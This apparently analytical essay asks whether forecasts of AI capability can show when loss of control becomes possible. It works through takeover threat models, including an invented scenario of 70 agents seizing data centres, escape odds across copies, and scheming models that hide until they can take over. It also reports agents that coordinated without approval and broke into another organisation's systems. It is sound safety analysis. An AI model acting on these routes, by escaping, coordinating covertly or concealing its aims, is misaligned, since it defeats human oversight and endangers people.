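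Propensities also vary with the situation. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that unapproved coordination between agents was about 47 times as common on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. Agents may have spent longer on the tasks they could not solve, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, to predict how often a model will coordinate in this way, a forecaster would need to know how many of its future tasks it will be unable to solve.

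**Affordances and permissions.** *The Loss of Control Playbook* defines affordances as the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, and permissions as the actions it has authority to take. For example, an AI with access to a social media site may be able to read posts but have no permission to publish them. Developers and their customers choose both, so they are among the easier parts of W to predict. But they partly depend on capability. The Playbook warns that advanced systems might manipulate people into granting more access, and a restriction does little to raise the threshold if a model can persuade people to lift it.

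**Copies.** The number of copies depends on chips and customers as well as on the model. If each agent has probability p of escaping within its allotted attempts, and N agents act independently, Bouke gives the probability that at least one escapes as

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 1 per cent with ten agents and about 63 per cent with a thousand. An escape here means any effect outside the approved limits, even a trivial one. Copies of one model are not really independent, because they share its weaknesses. If they all tend to fail together, the chance that at least one escapes can be as low as one in a thousand, but many would then escape at once, which may be more dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the number of copies an inadequate measure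 of effective capability, because copies also need hardware and permissions and may coordinate badly.

A perfect forecast would also have to cover the propensities of other AIs, which can guard against a dangerous model or join it. It would have to include defences such as secure software, spare infrastructure and the ability to disconnect a system quickly. Human response is the hardest part to predict. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a person who is supposed to oversee an AI needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A perfect forecast of AI behaviour would not show whether the engineer on duty will have any of these, or whether her managers will agree to switch off a system that half the company's customers depend on.

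### Four kinds of decisive advantage

So far, "taking over" has mostly meant something a single AI does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes four possibilities in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He starts with a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to disempower humanity if one tried.

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent.
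- **Coordination:** a set of AI agents would succeed if they worked together, and they are able to arrange it.
- **Short-term correlation:** people would lose power if a set of agents all made harmful bids for it within a short period, even with no agreement among them.
- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen even if the agents made their bids over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI ever has a unilateral advantage. But at some point, the only thing able to restrain a powerful agent A may be other powerful agents, B, C and D. Using them to restrain A would prevent it from having a unilateral advantage, but might give all four together a coordination advantage. People could avoid some of this risk by relying on tools that are not agents, or by keeping the agents from communicating.

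Agents that cannot communicate can still make correlated bids for power. Carlsmith mentions that a war or natural disaster could make many agents' bids more likely to succeed at the same time, and that one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to try. He considers a long-term advantage from correlation easier to avoid than a short-term one, because people have more time to notice and reverse each attempt.

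One forecast can put a model below some of these thresholds and above others. In an invented example, companies run 70 agents based on the same model. A perfect forecast shows that each agent can seize only one large data centre, and can do it within a morning. People can win back two data centres each evening. If rogue agents ever hold 50 at once, people cannot regain control.

| How the agents act | Most centres held at once, if people win back 2 a day | Most centres held at once, if people win back 4 a day |
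|---|---|---|
| One agent, alone | 1 | 1 |
| All 70 on one morning, by agreement | 70 | 70 |
| 10 a day for a week, without agreement | 58 | 46 |
| 1 a day for ten weeks, without agreement | 1 | 1 |

In the week-long case, the agents gain ten centres a day and people take back two, so the agents hold 48 after six days and 58 on the seventh morning. At that recovery rate, the model is below the unilateral and long-term correlation thresholds and above the short-term correlation threshold. It is above the coordination threshold only if the agents have some way to communicate. The correct forecast of what each agent can do is the same in every case.

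Control over a real society would depend on more than the number of data centres. The example also makes forecasting easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that somebody knows the recovery rate and the fatal number. Both are facts about the world that a forecast of the model's capabilities leaves out.

### How the threshold can move

If people double the recovery rate, the unchanged model drops below the short-term correlation threshold. If companies had run only 40 agents, the agents could never have held 50 centres, so they could not have reached any threshold. Buying enough chips to run 30 more agents would cross the short-term correlation threshold, even if the model and each agent's capabilities stayed the same.

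People can raise a threshold on purpose. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, compares a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built, with its "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Developers can widen the safety range by improving control over an AI's motives or limiting its options, and society can widen it by "hardening" the world against attack. The edge of the range corresponds only roughly to T. A capability forecast covers only the frontier, but Carlsmith says evaluators must track both the frontier and the range and predict where further development will put them.

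The threshold can also fall, probably without anyone intending it. The Playbook predicts that economic and strategic pressure will put AI into more critical work with broader permissions. A company might release a model that is safely below T in January, connect it to payment systems in March and power stations in June, and find it above T by the end of the year. A forecast of the model's capabilities made the previous autumn would still be completely accurate.

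Sienicki and Sienicki give this relation a name and a formula. Their capability–control gap is

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where the first term on the right is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences at time t, and the second is the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrain and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. They also introduce a hypothetical boundary, written G with the subscript "crit", beyond which a given set of controls is no longer adequate. Rearranging their condition for reaching it gives

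$$C_{\text{AI}}(t) \ge C_{\text{control}}(t) + G_{\text{crit}}$$

The right-hand side plays the same role as T, and a perfect capability forecast gives only the left-hand side. Someone who knew exactly how fast AI was improving would not know whether the gap was growing, let alone how close it was to the boundary.

Sienicki and Sienicki admit that the formula is less informative than it looks. Neither term has an agreed scale, and subtracting one from the other makes sense only if both are in the same units. They offer the gap as a way to organise questions and say it provides no universal safety threshold and no probability of catastrophe. The gap may widen and still leave plenty of margin, or stay constant and have been unsafe all along. They also warn that an overall score could hide one badly protected route behind improvements elsewhere. In the invented example, doubling the recovery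 rate does nothing about 70 agents that strike together, though it looks like a large gain in control. Crossing the boundary would show only that the controls were inadequate, and a catastrophe might not follow.

### Thresholds that many models reach together

The example also depended on the number 70, which no forecast of the model contains. Three of Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage depend mainly on what a whole population of AIs could do, and that population may include models from several rival developers.

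Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking each member of a group separately is not enough to show that the group is safe. The proof needs only three capabilities. One agent has ability u, another has ability v, and together they can reach a forbidden third that neither can reach alone. Spera acknowledges that the pattern is familiar in logic and computer security and that the counterexample is deliberately minimal. Of 900 recorded runs of AI systems using several tools, 42.6 per cent contained steps that required two or more abilities together. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure does not measure how often harmless abilities combine into dangerous ones, but it does suggest that capabilities often depend on each other in the way the proof requires.

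Two developers could therefore each have a perfect forecast showing that their own model is below the unilateral threshold, yet cross the coordination threshold together by releasing both models. Pooling the forecasts would help somewhat. Under Spera's exact test, a group is unsafe if and only if its combined abilities include at least one of the smallest combinations that lead to a forbidden result. But applying the test requires a list of those combinations, and for loss of control, having that list would amount to knowing the threshold.

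Developers also cannot be sure that agents will stay as separate as their operators intend. Bouke describes internal tests, disclosed in 2026, in which agents improvised a message board and broke into another organisation's live systems. This was far from a takeover, but it is relevant to whether a set of agents could coordinate, which is half of Carlsmith's definition of a coordination advantage.

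A developer can supply some of the missing information herself. She decides what access her model gets and how many copies run, so she can combine a forecast of its behaviour with a fairly good description of her data centre to predict whether it could escape. She knows much less about the agents her rivals will run next year, and less still about how governments and the public would react to an escape. Even a perfect forecast of the model therefore leaves more uncertain as the model's influence extends beyond what she controls.

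## What partial knowledge of the threshold would make forecasts useful

Knowing one fact about T, even without knowing where it lies, can make a worthless forecast valuable. The developer in the ten-level example would lose 100 if her next model crossed the threshold. The model will be one or four levels above today's best, T could be at any of ten levels, and she pauses whatever the forecast shows. If she learns only that T is at least 2, she knows that a one-level step can't cross it, so she builds whenever the forecast shows one and gains 1. That happens half the time, so the forecast is now worth 0.5 to her instead of nothing.

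Other facts about T have quite different effects.

| What she learns about T | Hazard of a one-level step (per cent) | Hazard of a four-level step (per cent) | Expected payoff without a forecast | Expected payoff with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| T is at least 2 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| T is at least 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.5 |
| T is at least 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
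| T is at most 4 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

She doesn't need the forecast if she knows that T is at least 5, since both steps are safe and she builds, or that T is at most 4, since neither step is acceptable and she pauses. A lower bound on T therefore adds most to a forecast's value when it is above the smallest possible next step and no higher than the largest.

She can also do well without knowing exactly where the threshold is. Suppose she has no forecast but can ask one yes-or-no question about T. If she asks whether T is at level 5 or above, the answer will be yes six times in ten. If she builds only when the answer is yes, she expects 0.6, as much as she would get from knowing T exactly.

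### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound is a claim that no model below a certain level can make loss of control possible. The experts set one when they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had already made the same judgement about weaker models, so the bound has risen as models have improved, but it covers only models that already exist. The ten-level example already assumes this bound, since T is at least one level above today's best model. To help with the next decision, a bound has to cover a model that hasn't been built yet.

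A lack of evidence for danger doesn't establish such a bound. Uuk and colleagues found weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, but they attribute this to immature evaluation science and say it does not mean the risk is low.

An upper bound is a claim that loss of control is possible by a certain level at the latest. Tests are better suited to supporting this kind of claim because, as Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, success in a test proves an ability, while failure may only mean that the testers went about it badly. If an AI repeatedly beat realistic defences in an exercise, people would have good reason to place it at or above T. General arguments about superintelligence also give an upper bound, though it may be far above the next model.

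A developer with both a forecast and an upper bound on the threshold can refuse any model that would reach the bound. If L is 100, she would have refused that model anyway. The bound matters more to people who are inclined to build. If L is 2, the developer builds after every forecast, because even a four-level step has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If she then learns that T is at most 4, the large step is certain to cross the threshold and its payoff falls to −1, while the small step still has an expected payoff of 0.5. She now pauses if she has no forecast, but with one she builds only when the step is small, which is half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.25. The main danger is that people will treat an upper bound as the threshold itself and assume that everything below it is safe.

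### Abilities that a takeover would need

The most practical way to get a lower bound on the threshold that covers future models is to find a necessary capability, one without which loss of control cannot happen. If a perfect forecast shows that the next model will lack it, that model is below the threshold. We can conclude this without knowing how far below the model is or which capabilities would be sufficient for loss of control.

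METR made an argument of this kind in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It focused on two precursors of an AI takeover. One is AI speeding up AI researchers' work more than tenfold or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to operate independently of people and evade shutdown. METR thought the overall risk of takeover was likely to be low if AI systems were capable of neither.

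The model had an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes, with an uncertainty range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. METR then forecast how high that figure could be by April 2026. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates, allowed for OpenAI having had similar models in-house for some time, and took a value near the top of the resulting range, 13 hours 25 minutes, as the worst case. Most other ways of extrapolating the trend stayed below 20 hours, and METR judged that even 20 hours was too little for either precursor.

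One reason for that judgement is that, in at least some areas, checking and correcting an AI's code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, so a tenfold speed-up is impossible until people hardly need to check it. The other is that agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An AI hiding from the police and fraud investigators would have to be much more reliable than those agents.

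A perfect forecast would have improved this argument by replacing the worst case with the true figure and removing the worry, which METR acknowledged, that a breakthrough might disrupt the trend. But it would not have added support for the claim that 20 hours is too little to be dangerous. METR also named a route outside its two precursors, in which AI agents sabotage work at AI companies, making it harder for people to prevent a later takeover.

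The argument covered about six months, and by the end of that period it was already hard to repeat. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so the same tasks could no longer show that a model's time horizon was below 20 hours.

The ability that agents lacked had also become narrower. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. METR expected that obstacle to shrink substantially within months. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most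 concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### What a missing ability proves

An AI can outperform humans without matching everything they do well, so a human strength may not be a necessary capability. People are tempted to assume that it is. When chess programs first overtook the best players, grandmasters probably still had a better feel for a position, but the programs won by searching through far more moves. Go programs that could beat any champion had a blind spot that much weaker players could learn to exploit. Anyone who had thought the missing skill was necessary for superhuman Go would have kept calling the programs weak long after they started winning. Similarly, the vending machine result is reassuring only if an AI needs that sort of competence to take control.

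A second difficulty is that there may be several routes to a takeover. Suppose there are exactly three. One needs hacking and self-copying, another needs persuasion and long-term planning, and the last needs deception and skill at AI research. No ability is part of every route, so a model that can't plan is shut out of only one. A model that can't hack, persuade or deceive is safe, because it lacks something each route needs. But this argument fails if there is a fourth route that nobody has listed, however accurately the model's abilities were forecast.

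Experts have not agreed on such a list. *The Loss of Control Playbook* compares the abilities named in the International AI Safety Report with those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both lists include deception, self-replication, AI research and an AI's awareness of its own situation. The report also names persuasion, hacking and several other abilities that the code leaves out, and some of the code's items are behaviours rather than abilities, such as seeking power. Researchers also disagree about what makes up a single ability, for instance whether an AI must be able to copy itself to survive on its own in the world.

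The Playbook notes that developers' thresholds usually treat each ability separately, so they miss dangerous combinations. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may pick up a missing component during a task from the information available to it. A model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task could therefore still complete the whole task. A forecast limited to what the model can do at the start would miss this, but a complete forecast would include what it can pick up along the way.

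All of this would matter less if the developer could tolerate some doubt about her list, and she can tolerate a little. Suppose a perfect forecast shows that the next model lacks an ability that she considers necessary. Let *q* be the probability that she is wrong and a takeover could do without it, and let *h* be the hazard of the step in that case. The remaining hazard is *q* times *h*, and building is worthwhile only if

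$$q < \frac{B}{L\,h}$$

With L = 100, she can take a one-level step if she is more than 90 per cent sure that the ability is necessary, and a four-level step if she is more than 97.5 per cent sure. Those are demanding thresholds, but a good argument might justify that much confidence. If the loss is a million times the benefit, her doubt that the ability is necessary must be below one in 100,000 even for a one-level step. I do not see how anyone could be that sure based on lists on which the experts disagree.

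Developers call this an inability argument. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), they had relied on it for most of their claims that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes what it requires. A red team, which plays the attacker, first lists the ways an AI or its users could cause an unacceptable outcome. It then designs simpler proxy tasks that an AI would have to manage before it could cause such an outcome in any of these ways. The AI must fail these tasks even after training on them, that training must reliably bring out what the AI can do, and the AI must remain unable to do the tasks for as long as people use it. The red team must also be able to compete with the AI and its users at finding dangerous strategies.

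A perfect forecast would settle the three requirements about how the AI performs, but not whether the list of strategies is complete, whether the proxy tasks are the right ones or whether the red team can compete. Competing will probably get harder for the red team as models improve, because a model that is better at most intellectual work may also be better at finding routes that people have missed.

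Requirements about performance are also difficult without a perfect forecast. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws in a test. When other researchers gave it better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several tries. A developer who had treated hacking as the necessary capability her model lacked would have been wrong about that model. Perfect forecasts would therefore be a large improvement, but mainly for someone who already had a sound list of requirements.

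### A sign that comes first

Another kind of partial knowledge is that some sign S always appears before models reach T. Developers who adopt tripwires depend on something like this. As long as S is absent, people can keep building without knowing what happens at T or why.

In the ten-level example, suppose that S always appears exactly one level below T and that today's best model doesn't show it. T must then be at least 2, so a small step is safe. A four-level step is also safe if the forecast shows that the new model will still lack S, because T must then be at least 6. T is that high in five of the nine remaining cases. The developer's expected payoff rises to about 0.78. It would be 0.5 if the forecast gave only the size of the step and she knew only that T was at least 2.

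Once S has appeared, the time left to respond matters most. Suppose that S is the ability to complete a project that takes a skilled person 40 hours, and that loss of control becomes possible at 160 hours, two doublings later. METR (2026) estimated in January that the length of task models can complete had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, S would come a little under nine months before T. If developers and governments need a year to agree on a halt and carry it out, they will be more than three months late, even if they picked the right sign and acted the day it appeared. At the slower pace METR found across all its data, about 197 days per doubling, they would have 13 months, which is just enough.

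If developers test for S only every three months, the delay may cut the lead time from nine months to six. Capability forecasts lengthen the lead time, which may be their best use. A developer who can forecast six months ahead knows that S is coming before any model shows it, so she has nearly 15 months to complete a response that takes a year.

The calculation works only because the example supplies the distance between S and T. Someone who knows only their order can't tell whether two doublings remain or a tenth of one. Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways a sign can fail. The gap may be smaller than expected, so that the sign and the danger both arrive between one test and the next. The danger may also come without the sign, or the same cause may produce both at once, such as a better method of drawing out what existing models can do. Perfect forecasts would solve the problem of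 infrequent tests, but they would not create a gap between the sign and the danger if there isn't one.

Yudkowsky gives a military example of this problem in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Before 1940, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border, but left the Ardennes forest less heavily defended. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days to cross the forest, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. They were right that the Germans would have to enter the forest before they could attack from the other side. But the Germans planned the crossing carefully, protected it from the air and got through too quickly for the French to respond. According to Yudkowsky, the French had also ignored war games suggesting that this might be possible. An AI developer who relies on a warning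 sign likewise has to estimate how soon the danger will follow and how quickly people can react.

Loss of control may sometimes have no clear starting point for a warning sign to precede. The Playbook suggests that small, contained failures may warn of larger ones, but it also says that control could be lost gradually, with nobody able to identify when people stopped being in control. People could then cross the threshold before any of the expected damage occurred.

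### A probability at every level

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, AI safety researcher Sam Marks proposed a picture with no single threshold. At each level of AI capability, he wrote, "there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe". He accepted that this means there will be critical tries, but argued that the probability depends heavily on how people use the weaker AIs that come first. People can research how to align and control those systems, harden the world against attack, and get the systems to do useful safety work. How much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. The process repeats for a limited number of rounds, until there is a catastrophe or people hand over to AIs that can manage the situation properly from then on.

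A developer with such a risk curve can look up the risk at the forecast level, multiply it by L and compare the result with B. Suppose B = 1, L = 100, and the curve shows a risk of 0.5 per cent one level up and 3 per cent four levels up. The small step then has an expected payoff of 0.5 and the large one −2. If the two are equally likely, a developer without a forecast would face an average payoff of −0.75 and pause, so the forecast is worth 0.25. If a year of safety work would cut both risks to a quarter, both steps would be worth taking and she would no longer need the forecast, but she would need to know whether the safety work will have that effect.

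In a sense she had a risk curve from the beginning, one that rises by 10 percentage points per level. Marks's picture is more useful than this only if somebody has good reasons for its numbers and the numbers are accurate near the risk at which her decision changes, which is 1 per cent when L = 100. If the small step is estimated to carry a 0.5 per cent risk but the true risk is 1.5 per cent, she builds when she should have paused.

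Nobody can obtain such figures by counting catastrophes, because nobody could continue counting after the first one. Evidence would have to come from parts of the problem, such as how often safeguards fail under attack or how well a safety method developed on one model works on the next. Marks gives no probabilities. He describes his disagreement with Yudkowsky as quantitative, about how much the preparation is worth, and says that the essay did not change his estimate. Another commenter says that Yudkowsky doubts people will learn enough from weaker systems, but has never denied that they will learn something.

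The risks also accumulate. Ten steps that each carry a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe carry a combined chance of almost 5 per cent, even though the developer judged each one worth taking. A society can't work out how many steps to allow from a curve that shows the developer which step to take next.

I think this is still the least misleading of the five kinds of knowledge, because it includes preparation in the estimate. A capability forecast supplies only one of the curve's two inputs.

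### When several parties must act together

A single developer can act on her own guess about the threshold. If several developers or governments have to hold back together, each also needs to believe that the others will, and a rough idea of the threshold may not be enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in groups of students. They found that cooperation collapsed when the students were unsure where a catastrophe would begin, but uncertainty about how bad it would be had little effect.

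In a later study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. They put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at 10 cents each and up to ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip contributed paid each member 5 cents, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost 15 euros. The students first announced a non-binding group target and personal pledge, then contributed once. For some groups the threshold was exactly 150 chips. For others it was equally likely to be anywhere in a range centred on 150, and a computerised wheel picked the number at the end.

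The theory behind the experiment predicts a sudden change at a particular width of range. Imagine that everyone else is contributing enough for the group to reach the top of the range. A student who keeps back one expensive chip saves 1 euro and loses the 5 cents it would have paid her, a gain of 95 cents. She also raises the chance of disaster by one divided by the width of the range, which has an expected cost of 15 euros divided by that width. Contributing is in her interest if

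$$\text{width} \le \frac{15}{1 - 0.05} \approx 15.8$$

So groups should succeed when the range is 10 chips wide and fail when it is 20 wide.

| Where the threshold could be | Width of the range | Groups out of ten certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they had pledged (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 | 98 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 | 80 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 | 55 |
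| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 | 46 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 | 18 |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. When the range was 20 or 30 chips wide, every group suffered it. With the widest range, 100 chips, one group reduced the probability of catastrophe by 7 per cent. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 changed the outcome far more than widening it from 20 to 100.

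In real negotiations, better knowledge of the threshold would probably arrive partway through. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested this with 240 people who played a ten-round game in groups of six. Ten groups knew from the start that they had to collect 120 dollars. The other thirty knew only that the target lay between 0 and 240 dollars. After five rounds, ten of these learned that it was between 84 and 156 dollars, and another ten that it was between 108 and 132. Judged against a target of 120 dollars, 90 per cent of groups succeeded when they knew the threshold from the start, 70 per cent when they learned the narrower range, 40 per cent when they learned the wider one, and 30 per cent when they learned nothing more. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70 and 30 per cent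 was not statistically significant, though the narrower range clearly raised contributions in the second half. Only two of the ten groups given that range collected the 132 dollars that would have guaranteed success.

These results are evidence about cooperation, not about where T is or whether AI has a threshold of this kind. Contributions in the games add up, so one generous player can make up for a selfish one, but in AI development a single developer can cross T no matter how many others hold back. The players also knew the range and the odds exactly. Nobody knows these for AI, and in a related game cooperation suffered most when players did not know even the probabilities.

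Learning that T is at most 4 was worth nothing to a careful developer working alone, but it can stop a race. The company in the earlier example counts a loss of 100 as only 5 because a rival would probably build the same model anyway. If T is equally likely to be at any of ten levels, a one-level step has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the company builds, and so does every rival that reasons the same way. If they all learn that T is at most 4, the hazard rises from 10 to 25 per cent, the payoff falls to −0.25 and each of them prefers to pause. As each sees the others pause, it has less reason to think that a rival would build anyway, so the loss it counts rises back towards 100.

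For that to happen, the companies would have to mean the same thing by T. The Playbook found that existing definitions of loss of control differ on whether people could regain it afterwards. It distinguishes bounded loss of control, which does great damage but which people can eventually contain, from strict loss of control, which is permanent and ends in outcomes such as human extinction. Of the 12 concrete scenarios on its scale, eight were bounded and four were strict. Bounded loss of control might become possible at a much lower level of capability than strict loss of control, so two governments could agree that the threshold is four levels away and still disagree about which models to stop.

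## What surviving earlier models shows about the threshold

Developers have released a long line of models since GPT-2, each more capable than the last, and none has permanently taken control from people. Even if the models up to level 5 have done no lasting harm, that does not prove that the threshold T is above level 5.

Surviving earlier models shows that none of them has taken control, but it doesn't show that they were all below the threshold T. A model that could take control might never try, because it may not have that goal or may be waiting for better odds. It may also have tried and failed without anybody noticing.

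The ten-level example hid this possibility by assuming that people lose control of every model that reaches T. On that assumption, five safe one-level steps prove that T is at least 6. Suppose instead that each model at or above T takes control with probability c, independently of the others. If T is at level 5, one of the five models has reached it, and if T is at level 1, all five have. The probability that T is at one of the first five levels, even though nothing has happened, is then

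$$P(T\le 5\mid \text{survival})=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5}(1-c)^j}{5+\sum_{j=1}^{5}(1-c)^j}$$

Before the first step, this probability was 50 per cent. After five safe steps, it is zero if c is 1, about 16 per cent if c is one half, and about 46 per cent if c is one in twenty. When c is that low, the developer learns almost nothing about T from the safe steps.

She may still be fairly safe. With c at one in twenty, the chance that the next model takes control is about 3 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if every model above T does so. But her safety depends on how her models behave, not on their distance from T, and their behaviour can change. If she thinks the distance protects her, she may relax the safety training that kept c low, or connect her models to systems that give them more to gain from taking control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that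 apparent success in aligning AI could make companies, governments and the public complacent.

The danger is greater if models wait to try to take control until they are almost certain to win. Suppose an AI makes no attempt until it is three levels above T. Surviving five levels then shows only that T is at least 3, and there is a 3 in 8 chance that today's best model has already reached T. Pausing, which was safe in the example, would no longer be safe, because the models already in use might take control later, once more copies are running or a customer has given them better tools.

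### The same record can raise or lower the hazard

Even if every model that reached the threshold T took control, so that surviving a model showed T was above its level, the next step up could be more or less dangerous than the last. If T is equally likely to be at any of ten levels, then after k safe levels it has 10 − k possible positions left, and the chance that the next level reaches it is 1/(10 − k). That chance is 10 per cent at the first level and rises to 20 per cent after five safe levels.

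Another developer might believe that the chance of T lying above level k is 1/(k + 1). For her, the hazard after k safe levels is

$$1-\frac{1/(k+2)}{1/(k+1)}=\frac{1}{k+2}$$

which starts at 50 per cent and falls to about 14 per cent after five.

| Safe levels so far | Hazard of the next level if T is equally likely to be at any of levels 1 to 10 (per cent) | Hazard if the chance that T exceeds level k is 1/(k + 1) (per cent) |
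|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 13 | 25 |
| 4 | 17 | 17 |
| 5 | 20 | 14 |
| 8 | 50 | 10 |
| 9 | 100 | 9 |

The two developers agree exactly after four safe levels. Neither makes a mistake after that, but each additional safe level worries one of them more and reassures the other.

The two developers differ because they held different beliefs before the first model. The one whose hazard falls could have assumed that every step carries the same risk, without knowing how large it is. If she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, her chance of surviving k steps is 1/(k + 1), and Laplace's rule of succession gives her estimate for the next step. Each safe model is then evidence that the risk is low. The other developer is sure that T is no higher than level 10, so each safe model leaves fewer levels where T could be. Somebody who already knew that each step carried a 10 per cent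 risk would learn nothing from the record of safe models.

If a sufficiently advanced AI could take control, there must be a limit to how capable AI can become before that is possible, unless defences improve as fast as the AI does. The risk must then rise eventually if developers keep building more capable models, even if the early ones were safe.

A falling hazard also helps less than it seems to. At L = 100, a developer should take a step only if its hazard is below 1 per cent, and on the more reassuring view she needs 99 safe levels before it gets that low. By her own reckoning, the chance of surviving those 99 levels was 1 per cent, so she can't sensibly plan to collect that evidence.

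Saying that T could be anywhere is also not enough to calculate the hazard. Suppose that capability is the length of task a model can complete, and T lies between 1 hour and 1,024 hours. One forecaster thinks T is equally likely to fall in any of the ten doublings in that range, and another thinks it is equally likely to fall in any of the hours. Both would probably say they have no idea where T is. But if models have safely reached 32 hours, the chance that the next doubling crosses T is 20 per cent for the first forecaster and about 3 per cent for the second.

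Surviving earlier models is evidence about T, even if losing control means extinction and nobody could ever examine a record with a failure in it. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he can still infer that the marksmen probably meant to miss. How much survival should reassure anyone depends on what they believed beforehand.

### Failures that grow with the models

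The record also includes many failures short of catastrophe. In his replies under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak relies on these much more than on the fact of survival. He pictures a sequence of models, M₁, M₂ and so on, with a matching sequence of problems for developers. In this picture, each problem differs only slightly from those they have already faced, so they never have to go straight from stopping a chatbot giving out drug recipes to stopping it taking over the world.

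Barak argues that disaster could arrive without notice only if some model Mₙ developed a tendency to act covertly, cared about nothing except taking over the world, identified with future models, and kept quiet until a model k generations later could act. He considers that combination unlikely. An AI that already ran a decent-sized company, for example, would have to keep pretending to be perfectly aligned instead of using the company for its own ends. It would have to hide its intentions flawlessly while still failing at other work, and he notes that current systems "are not perfect at anything". Several companies will also be running many copies of many models, so somebody should catch at least some of them.

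The argument from the number of copies is strong. If 500 copies each had an independent 99 per cent chance of hiding their aims, the chance that all of them would succeed would be under 1 per cent. Copies of one model are not independent, so the real figure would be higher, but concealment would still have to be extremely reliable.

Barak expects harm from AI to grow exponentially if things are going badly, much as capabilities have. If he is right, people would have a warning sign before T. The 2026 break-in by AI agents was at least the kind of larger failure he predicted, and people saw it. A forecaster could even try to extrapolate the worst harm from each generation of models to estimate when it would reach a level from which nobody could recover.

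I would not trust that extrapolation very far. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, any more than primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids travelled a tenth of the way to the moon. A commenter in Barak's thread objects similarly that present safety methods reduce how often failures happen but don't limit how severe they are. If a method cuts failures from one in a hundred tasks to one in a million, the one that remains could still be minor or fatal. Barak still expected many bad outcomes well before an extinction.

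Test results give some support to each side. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first published its tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims while pretending to cooperate) in December 2024. Its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* found that stronger models schemed more in those tests. The trend fits Barak's expectation that the problem will become visible as it grows. But Apollo Research expects the most capable models to realise more and more often that they are being tested, which makes the tests less useful. It also says its tests do not cleanly separate a model's ability to scheme from its tendency to do so.

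### Models that learn to hide first

Barak's argument depends on misaligned models staying bad at hiding for long enough. *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes up the same problem. In the thread, Greenblatt described how this assumption could fail. In his scenario, scheming AIs have fairly similar goals, so each is content to let a later one take over. Above some capability level X, all of them can reliably lie in wait undetected, but AIs acting together can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study schemers only below X, but their methods must keep working up to Y.

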